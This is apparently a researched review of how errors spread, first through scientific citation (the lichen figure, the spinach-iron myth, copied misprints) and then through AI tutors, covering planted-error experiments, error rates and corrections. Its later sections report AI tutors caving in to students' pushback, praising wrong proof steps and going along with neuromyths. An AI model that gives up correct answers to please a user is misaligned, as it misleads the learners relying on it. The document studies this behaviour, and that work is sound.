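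Becker and Fiellin think the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on patients' care, and see it more as an example of how companies and others influenced doctors. That seems the safer reading. A better test would be to compare the prescriptions of doctors who had heard the claim with those of similar doctors who had not.

### A number from a seminar

Porter and Jick had data, but there is no known evidence for the figure, repeated by many biologists, that lichens dominate about 8% of the Earth's land surface. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced it to a non-peer-reviewed text that Larson himself had published in 1987.

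Larson remembers hearing the figure as a graduate student in 1974, when the prominent lichen researcher Vernon Ahmadjian mentioned it in a seminar. None of the students asked where it came from. Larson repeated it at a conference in 1986 and in the written version the following year, without crediting Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian published the figure in *BioScience* and credited Larson, apparently not realising that Larson had got it from him.

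Drotos and colleagues found the figure in 76 academic articles, most of which cited either Larson or Ahmadjian. Ahmadjian had unknowingly cited himself, but a careful reader who looked up both sources might have been reassured to find two specialists who agreed.

The claim changed as it spread. Seventeen articles gave a different number, from 6% to 10%, and at least 12 stated it with certainty instead of as an estimate. At least 18 replaced dominance with something else, such as abundance or diversity. Other researchers have cited the 76 articles 4,125 times, mainly for other purposes, so the total indicates how widely people read the articles, not how often they repeated the figure.

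The true share could be 8%. Drotos and colleagues say no one knows, because measuring it would take satellite data and ground surveys around the world. They suspect the figure survived partly because it is plausible. If Ahmadjian had said 80%, one of the students would probably have objected.

### The myth about the spinach myth

Corrections can also spread without evidence. In a popular story about scientific carelessness, a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point and made spinach appear to have ten times its real iron content. German chemists found the mistake in the 1930s, but by then the cartoon sailor Popeye was eating spinach for strength. The haematologist Terence Hamblin told this story without giving a source in a 1981 *British Medical Journal* article about fraud and error in science.

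The Chartered College of Teaching's *This is the new myth* describes how the anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal traced one later version of the story back to Hamblin. An author named Larsson had cited Hamblin for it but changed some details. Both Larsson and Hamblin were warning readers about bad science at the time.

The criminologist Mike Sutton had also told the story, in a lecture on how bad data can mislead policymakers. In *Spinach, Iron and Popeye*, Sutton (2010) describes looking for a proper reference the next day, expecting it to take half an hour. After weeks, he had found no decimal error and no German chemists who corrected one. When asked, Hamblin could not remember where the story came from. Sutton also found that Popeye's creator had chosen spinach for its vitamin A.

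Changing details might have been a warning sign. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) notes that the German scientists' names vary between versions. Some writers blame Emil von Wolff in 1870, and others blame Gustav von Bunge around 1890. But a second version can also look like confirmation. A science writer at McGill University admits to repeating the story because it came from an author with an excellent reputation and Hamblin's article seemed to support it.

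Sutton's account needed correcting as well. Sutton had suggested that Hamblin made up the decimal error, but later found the story in publications by Arnold Bender from 1972 and 1977. Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, think the most likely origin is a table in a 1934 textbook, which showed that some earlier figures for spinach were more than ten times as high as others. The high figures were for dried spinach. Fresh spinach is roughly 90% water, so drying it raises the iron content per gram about tenfold, with no misplaced decimal point involved.

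There is now a rival explanation. *The wrong old narrative* reports a real decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article about dried peas and beans. Bender may have remembered that error and attached it to spinach.

Some versions of the debunking also wrongly taught students that spinach contains little iron. Sutton cites US government figures of 6.43 milligrams of iron in a 180-gram serving of boiled spinach and 4.42 in a 170-gram hamburger patty, though the body can use only a fraction of the iron in spinach. An AI tutor that confidently repeats the story of the decimal error would teach students a myth while appearing to correct one.

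### What repeated misprints reveal

These errors could hardly have lasted if everyone had read the sources they cited. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in reference lists to estimate how many people do. They examined a famous 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a wrong volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints among those 196, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

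A four-digit page number can be misprinted in about 10,000 ways, so two authors will rarely make the same mistake by chance. Some misprints are more likely than others, but even if one in 50 took this particular form, it would appear only about four times among the 196, not 78. Nearly all the authors who printed that page number must have copied it, directly or indirectly, from someone else's reference list.

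Let D be the number of distinct misprints and T the total. At least T − D = 151 authors repeated an earlier misprint, so they copied. If the other 45 all consulted the original, the share of readers is

D/T = 45/196 ≈ 23%.

This is an upper bound because some of the 45 probably made a new mistake while copying. But it applies only to citations with misprints, where authors who copy are bound to be over-represented.

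*Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) extends the argument to correct citations. Each new misprint led to about 3.4 copies on average (151/45). People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so they should copy correct ones about as often. Each reference taken from the original paper should therefore also lead to about 3.4 copies, which makes the share taken from the original 1/(1 + 3.4), or 23% again. Correcting for misprints that arise during copying multiplies this share, D/T, by (N − T)/(N − D), where N is the total number of citations, and lowers it to 22%. For twelve famous papers, the same method gave shares between 11% and 58%.

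Copying a reference doesn't prove that someone hasn't read the paper. A physicist might read it carefully and then paste the reference from a colleague's list to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that anyone who used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint, but they concede that their conclusion "cannot be rigorously proved". They also count anyone who took the reference from the original or another trusted source as a reader, even someone who looked only at the first page. The true share of readers could therefore be higher or lower than their estimate.

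The data also have smaller problems. Some authors repeated their own misprints in several papers, and allowing for this raises the upper bound from 23% to 29%. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the recorded misprints against the original articles, 16 were mistakes in the database. The method also works only for papers cited often enough to produce many misprints. The share of readers may be higher for an ordinary paper, which people are more likely to come across directly. The evidence for widespread copying is strong, but it doesn't establish that only 20% of authors read what they cite.

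### Many copies and no trail

Repetition can look like independent confirmation, which is the lesson here that applies most directly to AI tutors. Suppose a student thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false, and consults sources that are right about such statements 80% of the time. One source that endorses it multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes the probability 80%. Three independent sources raise the odds to 4³ = 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if two of them copied the third, the probability should stay at 80%. A student who finds the 8% figure for lichens in a textbook, on a website and in a tutor's answer probably has only one source, Ahmadjian.

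The tutor may be in a similar position, because its training text probably includes many articles that give the figure and few that say nobody has measured it. Unless the developer takes steps to favor better evidence, amplification in the literature could become a systematic error in the tutor. A tutor asked for a short, simple explanation might also drop a "may", as the myositis authors did, although none of these studies tested that.

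The methods in this section carry over less well, because they depend on a public record. Greenberg could reconstruct the myositis claim's history because every paper had a date and a list of references, and was still available to read years later. A tutor's answer usually appears in a private conversation and may name no source. Even when it names one, the model may have learned the claim elsewhere. If a tutor tells 50,000 students that lichens dominate 8% of the land, outsiders have no equivalent of a citation index for counting those answers. Distinctive mistakes can still reveal copying, as nonsense terms in training data have done, but an ordinary wrong number usually won't.

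The tutor's developer may be better placed to trace an error than Greenberg was. If it keeps records of conversations, it can search them for a known error and count how often the tutor gave it, without waiting for anyone to publish. Those records wouldn't show which students believed the error or repeated it to someone else.

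## What experiments show about learners who are taught errors

Experimenters can test whether students believe a tutor's errors by planting some and comparing learners who saw them with learners who didn't. Two teams presented such experiments at the same education conference in July 2025, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, errors cut learners' accuracy by more than half. In the other, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than learners who got no feedback.

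### Errors that most learners missed

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the material. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot whenever they liked. They also had an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with a button under every answer, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

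Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button, but the scores limit how many could have escaped harm. At the midpoints of the two ranges, accuracy fell from 63% to 27.5%, a loss of 35.5 points. If the groups were otherwise alike, the errors made learners get wrong at least 35.5/63, or about 56%, of the questions they would have got right.

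Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This is a sensible way for experts to save time, but it fails beginners, because a student who has never heard of a p-value knows nothing that would conflict with a wrong definition of one. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less were better at reporting its errors.

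Accuracy fell most among women and among learners who knew little statistics beforehand. Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. These differences are less certain than the overall drop, because Stevens News gives no figures for them and splitting 177 people into subgroups leaves few in each. Undetected errors also reduced learners' belief in their own ability (self-efficacy).

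The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways that fully random assignment would have evened out. The reported scores also come from practice problems that learners solved with the chatbot still available, so a wrong answer might reflect a false belief or just copying from the screen. The drop is probably larger than an average mistake would cause, because the researchers chose errors that bore directly on the topic, while many real mistakes concern points that are never tested.

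Li suggests that instructors might withhold such a chatbot from students until they know the basics of a concept. That would protect the learners who lost most, though they also most need an explanation. Learners who are bad at protecting themselves from errors could still help a developer, since a 15% reporting rate would produce four or five reports from a class of 30.

### Feedback that was always wrong

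In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues report a preregistered randomised trial with 252 learners. All worked on twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, which contained errors in 0%, 50% or 100% of cases depending on the group. A control group received no feedback. The learners answered the same questions before and after practice, and the researchers measured learning gain as the change in score.

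Learners with fully accurate feedback gained significantly more than the control group, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Those given wrong feedback also spent more time on the task and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners realised that something was wrong and learned by working harder to work out what. As in the statistics study, prior knowledge helped. Learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback.

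The trial's abstract reports no such advantage for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time. Mixed feedback may be the hardest kind to use, because learners can't safely ignore it or follow it. But chance could also explain the gap. With about 63 learners in each group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(1/63 + 1/63), or 0.18 standard deviations, so an effect would need to reach roughly 0.35 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate disadvantage of wrong feedback compared with accurate feedback.

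The abstract also contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback, so it is best not to rely on that result. It first reports that learners who saw only wrong feedback rated it more useful than the groups with 0% and 50% wrong feedback did, then that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

### Why the results differ

| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
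| Subject | introductory statistics | mathematics problems |
| Errors | false statements about the topic | faulty feedback on problems |
| Frequency | some answers | half or all of the feedback |
| Outcome | accuracy on practice problems | gain on repeated questions |
| Main comparison | chatbot without errors | no feedback |

Much of the conflict disappears because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues found that wrong answers were worse than right ones, while Steinbach and colleagues found that wrong feedback was better than none. Both could be true of the same tutor. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found the same order in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. Learners who read a language model's explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than those who read correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer.

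A wrong explanation can still teach something if most of it is right. Suppose a tutor shows a student how to find 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.15, but gives the answer as 14 instead of 12. A student who learns the method will still get the next problem right. But a student who learns from a tutor that a p-value is the probability that the hypothesis is true will misread every p-value from then on. The statistics chatbot's errors were probably more like the p-value example, while faulty help with mathematics problems is often more like the arithmetic mistake. Steinbach and colleagues call for research that separates types of error.

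How often a tutor makes mistakes also affects whether learners notice them. A learner who checks five answers has a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake if half of the tutor's answers are wrong, but only about a 5% chance if one in 100 is wrong. Real tutors can make even fewer mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM in a British trial. As tutors improve, learners see fewer errors but have less reason to doubt the ones that remain.

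Feedback that is always wrong may also become an exercise in finding mistakes. Teachers sometimes set such exercises, giving students an incorrect solution to explain and fix. Students can learn more from this than from solving problems or studying correct solutions, as Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues note in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*. UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a guide for university teachers, recommends pairing the incorrect solutions with prompts like "Why is this step wrong?" and taking care not to overwhelm novices. Students doing these exercises know there is a mistake to find, but a student using a trusted tutor gets no such prompt.

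Seeing a question twice can raise anyone's score, but the control group also saw the same questions twice, so familiarity can't explain why others gained more. However, identical questions test only whether a learner now gets those questions right. They could easily miss a false rule that the learner had picked up from the feedback and would apply to other problems.

Other research on feedback is less reassuring than the mathematics trial. Li and Hsu (2023), who studied mistakes in automatic grading, cite earlier experiments in which people given deliberately inaccurate feedback on simple tasks were less likely to master them. Telling students that a wrong answer is right is especially harmful because they are less likely to notice the error, according to research cited in *Beyond Correctness* (2025). Students whose correct answers are marked wrong have a reason to look again.

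The statistics experiment is the better guide to how a systematic error in an otherwise reliable tutor would affect learners, because its errors were plausible, concerned the ideas learners were trying to understand, and came from a source they had little reason to doubt.

### Making errors easier to notice

A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested two changes to the chatbot's style. Shorter answers helped learners notice errors that involved faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other resources more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed.

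The mixed result makes sense because a warning on every answer doesn't tell a learner which answer is wrong. Suppose a tutor is right 95 times in 100 and the warning makes a student ignore one answer in five, whether right or wrong. The student avoids one error but also ignores 19 correct answers. A warning that appeared mainly on doubtful answers would help more, but to warn about a systematic error, the tutor would have to express doubt about an answer it usually states with confidence.

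Showing people evidence seems to work better than leaving them to look it up. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports that people detected more false statements from a language model when researchers supplied web search results. The statistics learners also had search engines, but they first had to suspect that a search was worthwhile. Supplying the results had a commercial drawback, since people who discovered the model's errors rated it lower. If the web pages repeat the tutor's error, as many would for the story about spinach and the decimal point, search results will make the error more convincing.

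Teachers could also train students to expect errors. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers had students write instructions for their own chatbots. If a grading model rated the instructions poorly, the software rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong, without telling the student. This gives students practice with plausible mistakes, but it might also suggest to them that well-written instructions produce true answers, when a systematic error in a shared tutor can appear however carefully a student asks.

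### What a correction leaves behind

Psychologists have found that people often keep using information after learning it was false, a pattern called the continued influence effect. A student who believed a tutor's error may therefore still rely on it after being corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did this less when the reports gave another cause, such as arson.

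A correction seems to work better if it also gives the right explanation. A student who is told that the Earth's distance from the Sun doesn't cause the seasons, but not that the tilt of the Earth's axis does, still has no explanation for summer and may go back to the old one.

A correction can reduce belief in an error even when the continued influence effect is present. Suppose 10% of students believe a claim before being taught it, 60% believe it after a tutor teaches it, and 25% believe it after a correction. The correction has removed 35 of the 50 percentage points that the tutor added, but 15 remain. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), part of a dispute over how to average such studies, treats correction and persistence as two separate effects. Researchers who measure only one of them could call the same correction a success or a failure, depending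 on which they measure.

Experiments with general-knowledge questions have found that the surer people are of a wrong answer, the more likely they are to correct it after seeing the right one. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001), in *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected*, asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, showed them the correct one, and tested them again later. One explanation for the result is that people were surprised to be wrong and so paid more attention to the right answer.

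In *The Hypercorrection Effect Persists over a Week, but High-Confidence Errors Return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested whether this advantage lasts. They retested half of their participants immediately and the other half a week later. Those retested after a week had corrected fewer errors overall, though they were still more likely to correct the errors they had been confident in. But when participants failed to correct an error, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer if they had originally been confident in it.

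This is fairly good news for students who trusted a tutor's mistake, if someone tells them they were wrong. In these experiments, everyone saw the correct answer right after making the error. But a student whose tutor was wrong may never ask the same question again, and so may never see the developer's correction.

### Texts that name the mistake

A refutation text states a common misconception, identifies it as wrong and then explains the correct idea. One on the seasons might begin, "Many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. This is incorrect." An ordinary text would explain the tilt of the Earth's axis without mentioning the mistake.

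Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. They measured the advantage of refutation texts with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, adjusted slightly for sample size. The advantage in accurate beliefs was 0.37 on tests after reading and 0.36 in studies that measured the change from an earlier test. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means the average reader of a refutation text scores higher than about 64% of those who read an ordinary text.

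The effect of refutation texts is modest partly because the ordinary texts they are compared with also teach the correct idea, so the effect is only the extra gain from seeing the mistake named. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, students who read refutation texts improved from 36.3% to 58.8%, and those who read standard texts from 34.3% to 57.1%. Both groups learned a good deal, but naming the misconceptions made no significant difference.

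The medical students' confidence also rose, from 3.10 to 3.52 out of 5 among those who read refutation texts and from 3.23 to 3.58 among those who read standard ones. Both groups still got more than 40% of the answers wrong. A correction can therefore leave a class more confident on average while many of its mistakes remain.

The measured benefit can also depend on the type of test. *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts* reports that readers of refutation texts wrote better explanations than readers of ordinary texts but did no better on true/false questions. A developer who checked a correction only with multiple-choice or true/false questions might miss some of its benefit.

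Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, warns against taking any meta-analytic average at face value, because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. Danielson and colleagues found little sign that unpublished null results had inflated their average. Refutation texts helped on average, but the effects varied so widely that a teacher can't count on any particular text. On tests after reading, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect was 0.26 to 0.47, but a new study's effect would probably fall anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. The researchers examined 26 features of the texts, readers and studies, and none explained the variation.

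Two differences make it hard to apply this number to AI tutors. The studies mostly dealt with misconceptions readers already had, often from everyday life, whereas a student might have learned a tutor's error only last week. A recent error may be easier to correct, unless the student has practised using it. Danielson and colleagues also left out interactive teaching, including conversations with intelligent tutoring systems. A tutor that asks a student to explain the seasons and responds to the answer could do better than a fixed text, but we can't tell from their average.

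### How long corrections last

Danielson and colleagues found no significant relationship between the size of the effect and the delay before the test, but the individual studies they describe are less consistent. In one, a text that refuted myths about autism helped teachers and other professionals immediately, but the benefit had faded by a later test. In another, refutation texts still had an advantage six months after instruction.

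Practising teachers can pass a misconception on to every new class. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which refutation texts corrected teachers' misconceptions about education at first, but all the effects disappeared within a month. The texts never changed the teachers' intentions to use methods based on those misconceptions. If a tutor's error has reached teachers, one well-written correction may not be enough to keep it out of their lessons.

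There is much less evidence on how long learners keep believing errors from AI tutors. The published abstracts of the two 2025 experiments and the 2026 follow-up mention no test given weeks or months later, and Steinbach and colleagues list long-term effects as a subject for future research.

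## How often AI tutors err, and whether they err alike

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers set the tutor's error rate. In tests of real tutors, error rates have ranged from 0.14% to more than 60%, depending largely on the task and on what the testers counted as an error.

### Sporadic and systematic mistakes in mathematics

The December 2022 version of ChatGPT got both the working and the answer wrong on an average of 32% of textbook problems in algebra and statistics. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) report this in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, for which six undergraduates checked its solutions to 75 problems. Current models are far better at algebra, but the researchers' next step is still a good way to separate sporadic errors from systematic ones.

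Researchers asked ChatGPT each question ten times and kept the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. The error rate fell from 25% to 0% in elementary algebra, from 47% to 2% in intermediate algebra and from 27% to 2% in college algebra, so nearly all the algebra errors were sporadic. In statistics the rate fell only from 29% to 13%, which suggests that on nearly half of the problems it got wrong, ChatGPT gave a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

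Taking the most common answer helps only if the tutor usually gets the question right. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer. If the tutor is right 80% of the time, the most common of ten answers will be right 98% of the time (with ties settled at random). If the tutor is right only 40% of the time, that falls to 27%. Voting, like lowering the temperature, makes sporadic errors rarer but systematic errors more common.

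Testers can also tell the two kinds of error apart by asking each question several times. Suppose two tutors both score 97% on 1,000 questions. The first gets the same 30 questions wrong every time, while the second has a 3% chance of error each time it answers a question. If testers ask each question five times and give credit only when all five answers are right, the first tutor still scores 97%, but the second falls to 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The second tutor scores lower on this test, although the first tutor's 30 errors are more likely to become entrenched.

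### A tutor with a human checking every message

The best evidence on an AI tutor in real classrooms comes from a British trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform, ran it with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When students in the tutoring group got a question wrong, they entered a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM. In the LearnLM chats, a human tutor read every message and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

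According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 25.6%. The most common reason for edits was pacing (44%). LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had understood and wanted to leave. Another 20% of edits changed the tone.

A third of the edits, affecting about 311 messages (8.6% of all drafts), improved "factual or contextual clarity". The human tutors found only five factual errors (0.14%), so most of the 311 messages were presumably confusing rather than false. In one, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you in this context", and the tutor changed the question to how many students were in the class.

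None of the five errors taught a false rule. In one, LearnLM asked a student to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and a human tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another draft contained a stray foreign word for "triangle". The other three got a detail of the exercise or the student's answer wrong, such as mistaking "impossible" for "certain". These errors might confuse one student, but a teacher is unlikely to copy them into a worksheet.

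The true error rate could be higher than 0.14%, because the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had edited, so any mistake they missed the first time wasn't counted. LearnLM's task was also unusually easy, because it was given the correct solution, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, and was instructed to guide students with questions. A student who asks a general chatbot why the Roman Empire fell provides none of this.

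Even at an error rate of 0.14%, a student who reads 100 messages has about a 13% chance of seeing at least one error. In the trial, a human tutor could catch errors before the student saw them.

After help from LearnLM, 93.0% of students got the question right on their second try, compared with 91.2% after help from a human tutor and 65.4% after a pre-written hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on that question is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. These results are for LearnLM with a qualified teacher correcting it, and most students use chatbots without that supervision.

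### Mistakes that tutors fail to correct

AI tutors also have to judge students' work, and they seem to be much worse at this than at stating facts. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) tested a Gemini voice model that could see the screens of children learning Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks.

The researchers first tried the tutor themselves on 24 programs containing typical mistakes. It made a factual error in 15.3% of its 124 replies. In replies about a mistake in the program, it failed to address the mistake 15.7% of the time. When 23 German children aged 9 to 13 then used the tutor in class, this failure rate rose to 61.5% of 603 replies.

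In the first test, an adult with a studio microphone sat in a quiet room and began by describing what was going wrong, whereas the children in the second mostly gave short replies to the tutor's questions. Google also updated the model between the tests. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but a developer who tests a tutor only with articulate adults may greatly underestimate how often it will fail children. Nine of the 23 children said that the tutor's answers were always correct, although they had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong.

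Some models often praise a student's mistake, which is worse than overlooking it, because a tutor that overlooks a mistake hasn't necessarily said anything false. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models' feedback on single steps in logic proofs, using 10,836 pairs of steps and feedback. The researchers had mapped every valid route through each proof, so they knew whether each step was the best one, valid but roundabout, or wrong.

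| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Valid but roundabout steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 54% | 26% |
| o3 | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 91% |

Llama accepted few wrong steps, but only because it rejected nearly everything that differed from the expected answer. All seven models did very well on the best steps, so a test made up mostly of those would have missed the problem. Showing the models the full expert solution for the step made almost no difference.

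In one wrong step, the student went from "it is not the case that G is false and B is true" to "G and B are both true". The feedback began, "Great job applying double negation here!" But the first statement rules out only one combination, so G and B could both be false.

These are old models, and the way Yasir and colleagues simulated students may have made the models look worse at catching mistakes. Each model played both student and tutor, so it marked steps it had proposed itself. A model that treated a step as valid when proposing it will often mark it as correct too. The researchers say the simulated mistakes resembled those in real students' records, but the models might still have caught more mistakes if someone else had made them.

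### Agreeing with a student's false belief

An AI tutor may agree with a student's mistake even when it can identify the mistake. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, measured it with short scripted conversations in six subjects. In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student pushes back. The researchers scored only the tutor's reply to the pushback.

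The student pushed back by either citing an authority (something like "my notes say I'm right"), asking the tutor not to tell them they were wrong, or defending the misconception with advanced terms that didn't apply, such as bringing relativity into a beginner's question about motion.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
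| Appeal to feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misplaced advanced terms | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The two models gave in on 14.1% of 4,529 replies, and how confident the student sounded made little difference in most cases. The true figure is probably higher. Two models marked the replies first, and the researchers reviewed every reply on which the markers disagreed. They also checked 98 replies that both markers had passed, and decided that the tutor had given in on ten of them. If that sample was typical, the tutors also gave in on about 10% of the remaining 86%, which would raise the total to roughly 23%.

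Some of these judgements are debatable. A teacher might reasonably soften a correction for an upset student, or defer to the notation in a student's notes. Kasneci and Kasneci say they counted a reply as a failure only if it endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. They also wrote the conversations to invite agreement, so 14% isn't an estimate of how often tutors give in during ordinary use.

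Sycophantic errors depend on what the student says, so they are neither clearly systematic nor clearly sporadic. A tutor could tell 95 students that heavier objects don't fall faster in a vacuum, yet agree with five who insist that they do. This would reinforce the misconception only among students who already believed it. Testers who asked only neutral questions would miss the error.

Giving in can also lead a tutor to the right answer. When a reporter for The Hechinger Report gave Khanmigo a correct answer to an algebra problem, it said the answer was wrong. It agreed after she typed the same answer three times. Students can't learn much from a tutor's agreement if they can get it by repeating themselves.

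Longer conversations may make tutors worse in other ways. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with scripted students who gradually steered the tutor towards bad teaching. One measure of failure rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer conversations. The benchmark counts many kinds of bad teaching, including giving a correct solution before the student has had a chance to think, so these figures are not rates of false statements.

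### Tests on well-known myths

AI tutors may already be more reliable than many textbooks when someone asks directly about a famous myth. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) draws on a published list of 50 popular myths, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality, and reports that people were more likely than models to believe them.

In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues found much the same for neuromyths, which are false beliefs about the brain and learning that many teachers hold. When the researchers hid the myths in practical requests, the models often failed to point them out. For example, a model might clearly say no when a teacher asks whether pupils are either left-brained or right-brained, but still list activities for right-brained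 pupils when the teacher requests them.

The models corrected more of the hidden myths when asked to correct unsupported assumptions. But teachers who believe a myth have no particular reason to ask for this. In a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, Spitzer questions whether schools want teaching aids that, unless told otherwise, "provide answers that are only coincidentally correct".

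Models don't beat people on every set of myths. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared three models with people in Spain on 18 myths and 10 facts about autism, and the models did worse. The participants were better educated than the general population, which made them harder to beat. With only 18 myths, a few statements could also have decided the result.

A more basic limit of all these tests is that researchers can only test for myths they know about. By the time a myth appears on such a list, people have usually published refutations of it, and models have probably been trained on some of them. The claim that lichens dominate 8% of land would have been a harder test, because until Drotos and colleagues investigated it, a tester would probably have marked it correct.

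### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A student who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but this helps less if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

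Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A likely reason is that developers train on much of the same text. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Agreement that close suggests a common origin, as it did with the misprints in reference lists.

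For most pairs of models, though, random guessing is too low a baseline. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. If three quarters of all wrong answers go to one option and the rest split evenly between two others, two independent students who both answer wrongly will choose the same option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues found almost the same rate for models.

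Mistakes in the answer key might also explain part of the finding that accurate models err alike. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a related objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, although Garg also worked on the earlier paper. They argue that a fair baseline should account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of answering each of 80 easy questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of 20 hard ones. They will both be wrong on about 13 questions, even though neither influences the other. Ignoring difficulty would give an estimate of only 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, because both models average 80%.

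To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used a standard model from educational testing. It gives the probability that model j gets item i right as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which also allows for tempting wrong options. Once they had done this, most of the extra agreement between models shrank, and some of it became slightly negative.

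But this method can also hide shared errors. When Jo and colleagues applied it only to OpenAI's models, the models appeared to err independently, which is hard to believe, because the method attributed their common mistakes to hard questions. As the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the OpenAI models' errors began to look alike again. If every model repeated the same myth, the method would classify the question as hard.

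Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. The correct figure for how much models err alike therefore depends on the baseline, models and questions that researchers choose.

A student who checks one chatbot's answer against another's is equally misled by a shared wrong answer whether both chatbots learned it from the same websites or the question is just hard. But the cause matters to a school deciding whether to buy tutors from several companies. If models share errors because of their training, a human teacher might catch them, but if the questions are hard for everyone, the teacher may miss them too.

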